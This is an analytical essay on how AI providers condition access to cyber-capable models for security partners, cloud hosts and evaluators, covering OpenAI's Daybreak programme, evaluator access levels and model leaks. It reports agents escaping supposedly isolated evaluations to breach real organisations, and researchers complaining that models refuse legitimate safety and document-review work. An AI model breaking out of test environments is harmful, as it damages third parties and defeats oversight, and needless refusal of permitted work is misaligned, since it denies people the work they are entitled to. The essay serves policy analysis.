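The government's interest in Mythos in April suggests that Anthropic had something it couldn't easily get elsewhere, at least for cybersecurity. But the Pentagon didn't soften its position on the two limits, and it continued to defend the exclusion in court while other parts of the government discussed using the model. This suggests that scarcity alone isn't enough to give a provider leverage. However, Anthropic wasn't using all of its bargaining power, since it had committed resources to securing critical software at no charge to national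 security customers.

Anthropic's refusal could restrict what the military did with Claude, but there is no sign that it led the Pentagon to adopt a new safety practice. The Pentagon could use another company's model for the same purposes. Evidence of influence would have to come from what the Pentagon did later, such as adopting stricter rules on human control of weapons or banning mass domestic surveillance in its contracts with Anthropic's rivals. Researchers would then have to establish whether officials made those changes because of Anthropic, Congress or their own experience with AI.

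## Vetted partners, cloud hosts and evaluators: conditions and failures

The Pentagon could choose among several companies willing to supply a general-purpose model without Anthropic's two limits. A security team has fewer options if it wants a model that will write working exploits to test the team's own defences, because providers block most such requests from ordinary customers. A provider should therefore have unusually strong leverage when it decides who may use its cyber models.

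According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests in an internal test of advanced cyber work, such as developing exploit chains. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2% with safeguards loosened for approved defenders.

The specialised model's main advantage is fewer refusals. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol in one test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits and another of finding and describing new ones. But Sol scored higher in a third test, of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to the specialised model sometimes writing shorter reports. A team could also download an open-weight model and train away its refusals, if it could accept a model several months behind the latest ones. OpenAI's leverage is greatest over teams that need both the latest abilities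 and few refusals.

### What OpenAI asks for

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further levels of verification. It now calls the programme Daybreak and runs it in two tiers. Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware. Red adds the specialised cyber models for customers that carry out authorised attacks to test a system. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says a commercial contract does not guarantee access to either tier.

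An organisation that applies has to describe its security work and prove its identity to an outside verification company. OpenAI then does its own review of the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant could improve cybersecurity more widely, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, needs separate approval.

Approved organisations must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red, so that staff log in through their employer's identity system. To reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API, they normally also have to list the internet addresses they will connect from, so that a stolen API key wouldn't work from elsewhere. Individual members need a physical security key, a small device that helps prove who is logging in. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off within an organisation until an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects.

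Customers may use Daybreak only for their own defensive work, on systems they own or have permission to test. They can't resell it or build it into a product. Security vendors that want to do so can apply to a separate partner programme, where OpenAI's engineering support covers safeguards and controls. That support could let OpenAI influence a product's design before launch.

Daybreak doesn't exempt customers from OpenAI's usual logging. Projects that have an exemption and want GPT-6 Cyber generally have to accept OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, presumably so that OpenAI can still run safety checks on prompts it doesn't store. Customers should also name who will run their first project and who will review it, and keep people involved in decisions about serious findings and repairs.

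OpenAI's terms for participants, as of August 2026, require a customer to report suspected misuse of its credentials immediately, including its own staff using the model for an unapproved purpose. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with those credentials. If someone uses them in breach of the terms and a victim claims compensation from OpenAI, the customer must pay, and the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply.

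A small security company that let its credentials leak could therefore face a bill far larger than its annual fees. That risk gives it a reason to guard its credentials even if OpenAI never checks, although a victim would first have to trace the harm and bring a claim. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept such a term.

| Condition | Effect on the recipient | What OpenAI can check |
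|---|---|---|
| Business and identity checks | Screens applicants | The documents they supply |
| Single sign-on for Red | Changes how staff log in, unless they already did so | Account settings |
| Listed internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Restricts where staff can work from | Each connection |
| Physical keys for individual members | Changes how they log in, unless they already had one | Whether the account has a key |
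| Internal, authorised work only | Limits what the recipient does with the model | Prompts, where it keeps them, but rarely whether a system's owner gave permission |
| Human review of serious findings | Changes how the recipient acts on results | Very little |
| Immediate reports of misuse | Gives the recipient a reason to watch its own staff | Only what the recipient reports |

OpenAI can most easily check conditions on accounts and connections, but these apply only where the customer uses Daybreak. A bank could enforce single sign-on in its Red workspace and leave weak passwords on the rest of its systems.

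OpenAI can also add requirements later, or suspend a customer without a refund, at its sole discretion. It can therefore ask for documents or extra controls first, which is a milder penalty than cutting the customer off. But this discretion also exposes customers to the hold-up problem.

The government version of the programme bans offensive operations, some of which are lawful, so it is stricter than the "any lawful use" clause the Pentagon demanded in its AI contracts. But agencies that join have applied for a product meant for defensive use, so the ban doesn't show that OpenAI could impose the same limit on the military's other uses of its models.

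Anthropic also gives vetted partners access that ordinary customers lack, through its Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work.

### Screening customers or improving them

Screening users can also help providers decide which requests to answer. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that providers often can't tell from a request's content whether it is safe to answer. A question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Wybitul suggests refusing such questions by default and answering them for users who have verified their identity. For moderately risky subjects, an identity check costing less than $2 might be enough. For the riskiest, users would need a professional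 certificate, such as one for handling dangerous pathogens.

Requiring a certificate could change how a laboratory works if the laboratory trained its staff to earn one in order to get the model. The provider would then have leverage without having to inspect the laboratory. An identity check doesn't change the laboratory's practices. But some countries don't offer the relevant certificates, and Wybitul acknowledges that the scheme could shut out legitimate researchers there. The scheme would also link people's real identities to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance.

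Leverage is hard to measure here because vetting may select organisations that already have good practices rather than improve them. A bank with an excellent security team will probably pass OpenAI's checks and change little. A hospital with weak account security may need the model more, because it can't afford experts to look for vulnerabilities, but it is also more likely to let an attacker steal its access. Rejecting the hospital may be the safe decision, but it improves the hospital's practices only if the hospital learns what to fix and can apply again.

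In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants that its verification process allowed no retries or appeals, and that its support staff couldn't explain individual results. A rejected applicant therefore had little reason to improve its safety practices. OpenAI's terms for GPT-6 Cyber create a stronger incentive, because an approved organisation knows what security setup is required and gets access only after OpenAI verifies that the setup is in place.

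Also in August, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Blue after finding a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, without promising to restore their access. OpenAI may have been wrong to approve some of them in the first place, in which case removing them made the programme safer. But a researcher who had followed every rule could also have lost access, which makes the threat of a cut-off a weaker incentive to follow the rules.

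The rule on physical keys would be a fairly good test of leverage, because it had a deadline of 1 September. OpenAI's records should show how many individual members already had a key when it announced the rule on 10 August, how many added one before the deadline, and how many left. Members who added one before the deadline probably did so because they wanted the model. A similar count for single sign-on would be less informative, since companies have many other reasons to adopt it.

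### When a cloud company runs the model

Customers can also use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service, but they still need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can therefore screen customers even when AWS runs the cyber models, but it is less able to monitor how customers use them, because AWS normally doesn't share prompts with the companies whose models it hosts. Unless AWS passes on a warning, OpenAI may learn of misuse only if the customer reports it.

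A host that also builds its own products from the model is harder to control. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint safety board to approve major releases, but Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India before the board had approved it. If so, Microsoft already had a working model, and the board had nothing to withhold. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for investment and computing power, so it would have struggled to threaten a cut-off. Such a board can influence a host only if the host needs its approval in practice, for example because the provider withholds a key needed to run the model until the board approves.

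The alleged failure concerned when a trusted partner made the model available to users. Nobody stole the model, so the frameworks that commit developers to protecting their weights at outside hosts would not have prevented this.

### What evaluators need, and what providers can ask of them

Evaluators are a harder case than security teams because a thorough test may require more access than any customer gets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the trade-off between access and security in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held workshops and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, government officials and AI company staff. Google supported the project.

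They describe three levels of access:

- With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, but sees nothing inside the model.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may allow fine-tuning.
- White-box access opens up everything, including the weights and the training data.

An evaluator with only black-box access may see that a model refuses a dangerous request but misunderstand why. Fuller access could let the evaluator find out, but it could also let a thief who broke into the evaluator's systems take more. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and ordinary prompting as one of the least risky. Stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after a test has ended, make every kind of access riskier. The ratings rest partly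 on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

Many of the remedies Hurel and colleagues propose would change what evaluators do. A developer would assess an evaluator's security before granting access. Evaluators would train and screen their staff, store the model's answers securely and report incidents, and their access would expire automatically. The proposals make developers responsible for all the technical controls, but divide responsibility for the contractual ones between developers and evaluators.

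A security assessment could give a provider leverage if it told an evaluator what was wrong and the provider kept its offer of access open. Some evaluators would find the requirements harder to afford than others. A company that tests models for several developers can spread the cost of a secure laboratory across its contracts, but a university group that wants to run one experiment can't, and might give up. Hurel and colleagues warn that tight restrictions have already limited where and how independent researchers can test models.

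European rules limit a provider's leverage over evaluators. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. But nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. A company could probably satisfy the code while turning away a particular evaluator, so each evaluator still has a reason to meet the company's conditions.

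The RUSI framework, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026, concentrates on people who steal, misuse or accidentally expose a model. It mostly leaves out cases where the model does something its developer didn't intend, and the most serious failures that summer were of this kind.

### Leaks and breaches

In the early failures, model weights leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers LLaMA, a language model still under development. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection. Meta had checked who the researchers were but had given them files that any of them could copy. In 2024 a Mistral model leaked through a customer.

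After a leak like these, the threat of losing future models could still make other partners more careful, but the incentive is weak for every partner if the developer can't tell whose copy leaked.

In April 2026 someone reportedly gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. Contractors are a weak point in any vetting scheme because the provider checks its partner but relies on that partner to control everyone working for it. A term like OpenAI's, which limits credentials to staff who need them, addresses this risk, but the provider may not learn of a breach until someone uses the model suspiciously. A provider that hosts the model can at least end the intruder's access, which Meta couldn't do once LLaMA was on BitTorrent.

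Hurel and colleagues describe an earlier, less serious lapse at another Anthropic contractor, which left a folder open to anyone on the internet. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. The press report on the folder gave no evidence that anyone had misused it.

In summer 2026, models attacked real organisations during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A model also reached a real company during a Meta test. Meta blamed its partner Irregular, which specialises in cyber evaluations. Google confirmed a similar test.

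Meta had an obvious interest in blaming its partner. Responsibility for such a test is usually divided, because one organisation may build the test environment while the other supplies the model and decides which safeguards to turn off. If the environment had an open connection to the internet, whoever built it made a mistake. But the developer could have asked for proof that the environment was sealed before supplying a model trained to break into computers.

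An evaluator that works for several developers could spread good or bad practice between them. If one developer made the evaluator seal its test environments properly, the others would benefit without having asked. Each developer might therefore leave it to the others to inspect the evaluator.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. Such a halt puts pressure on evaluators, since a company that specialises in cyber tests loses work until the developer is satisfied. It also harms safety, because nobody outside the developer is checking the model's cyber abilities in the meantime. A developer that needed outside results before it could release a model would find a long halt hard to sustain.

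### Whether conditions tightened only after failures

OpenAI had tightened its partners' account security before the attack on Hugging Face. From 1 June 2026 it required individual members who used its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their sign-on system resisted phishing. At that time, passkeys stored in software met OpenAI's standard for account protection.

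After the attack, OpenAI required a physical key for every individual account in the programme. By the end of November it also required organisations to enforce single sign-on for Red. The timing suggests that the attack had some influence, but OpenAI announced the key rule in the same post as GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it might have wanted stricter rules for a more permissive model anyway.

OpenAI has tightened access to newer models in other ways. Blue customers can get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red approval to get them from GPT-6.2 Sol. This looks more like a response to growing capability than to a particular failure.

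The new rule on keys also did little to address what had gone wrong in July. A physical key protects a researcher's account from being taken over by a thief, but it doesn't stop an AI agent from leaving the environment in which an authorised researcher is running it. Isolating the agent, monitoring its actions and limiting which systems it may access would have been more relevant, but OpenAI only recommended these as best practice. It "strongly encouraged" customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

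Ease of checking probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI can refuse a login that doesn't use a key, but it would have to examine a customer's network or ask for evidence to find out whether the customer's test environment is sealed. It could do this for its riskiest models before granting access, when its bargaining position is strongest. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

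After its leak, by contrast, Meta released later Llama models with open weights and stopped screening individual researchers. Failures don't reliably lead to stricter conditions, and a developer may stop trying to control its partners if it decides it can't.

### Evaluators who depend on goodwill

A provider has more leverage over an evaluator than over almost any customer. An app developer that loses Claude can switch to GPT-6, but an evaluator can't find out whether Claude is dangerous by testing GPT-6. This dependence could make an evaluator seal its test environment, but it could also make the evaluator hesitate to criticise the provider.

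The LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties* started a discussion of this among people in the field in 2026. It warned that outside researchers might fall further behind the companies' own staff, because companies could delay releases or keep their best models to themselves. It estimated that public models would probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months.

Some researchers were already having trouble with safeguards. One wrote that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for their safety research and that Claude Fable 5 refused an even broader range of their work. Another, who works on strategy at the research group Forethought, said Fable often blocked them when they were only reviewing documents. Companies had programmes for loosening cyber safeguards, but one commenter knew of no equivalent for safeguards on AI research.

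The conversation then turned to whether METR could say publicly what access it had. A commenter who appeared to work there wrote that METR had made no public statements about this outside its published evaluations. The commenter guessed that METR would mention missing access in its report on a model, and would tell the government if the gap meant it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe, but said this would depend on METR's agreement with the company.

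Others suggested that evaluators should keep special access quiet because it might attract hackers or lead other groups to pester the company for the same access. One commenter in *Model access for third-parties* found the second reason convincing as long as evaluators were "relying solely on [companies'] goodwill". This is a clear example of the concern about dependence, since the commenter wanted evaluators to withhold information to make providing access more convenient for companies.

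Several people disagreed. One replied that a company loses almost nothing by refusing a request, and that evaluators were making the companies' arguments for them. Another thought it would be clearly bad if evaluators had barred themselves from raising the issue publicly.

A handful of forum comments can show how some people in the field think, but none described an evaluator softening or burying a finding. There is also evidence against the worry that evaluators do this. One participant said openly that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, didn't have access to a version of Fable without its safeguards on AI research. METR publicly reported that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for testing before release. METR also published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, which embarrassed a company it depends on for access.

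Self-censorship by evaluators would be hard to detect, because criticism they decide not to write leaves no trace. It is also more likely over small matters than large ones. An evaluator that found a model helping to design weapons would have strong reasons to say so, but it might not complain about late access or missing information, especially with the next model due in a few months. The METR commenter wrote that METR was not very adversarial towards companies from day to day, and had options it chose not to use.

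Evaluators could reduce their dependence by accepting access only on certain terms. A contract could guarantee their right to publish, including about any access they were refused, and let the company remove only information that would help an attacker. It could also let the company end access for a listed security failure, such as an unsealed test environment, but not for an unwelcome conclusion. An evaluator that lost access, and anyone reading its next report, would then know whether it had to fix its security.
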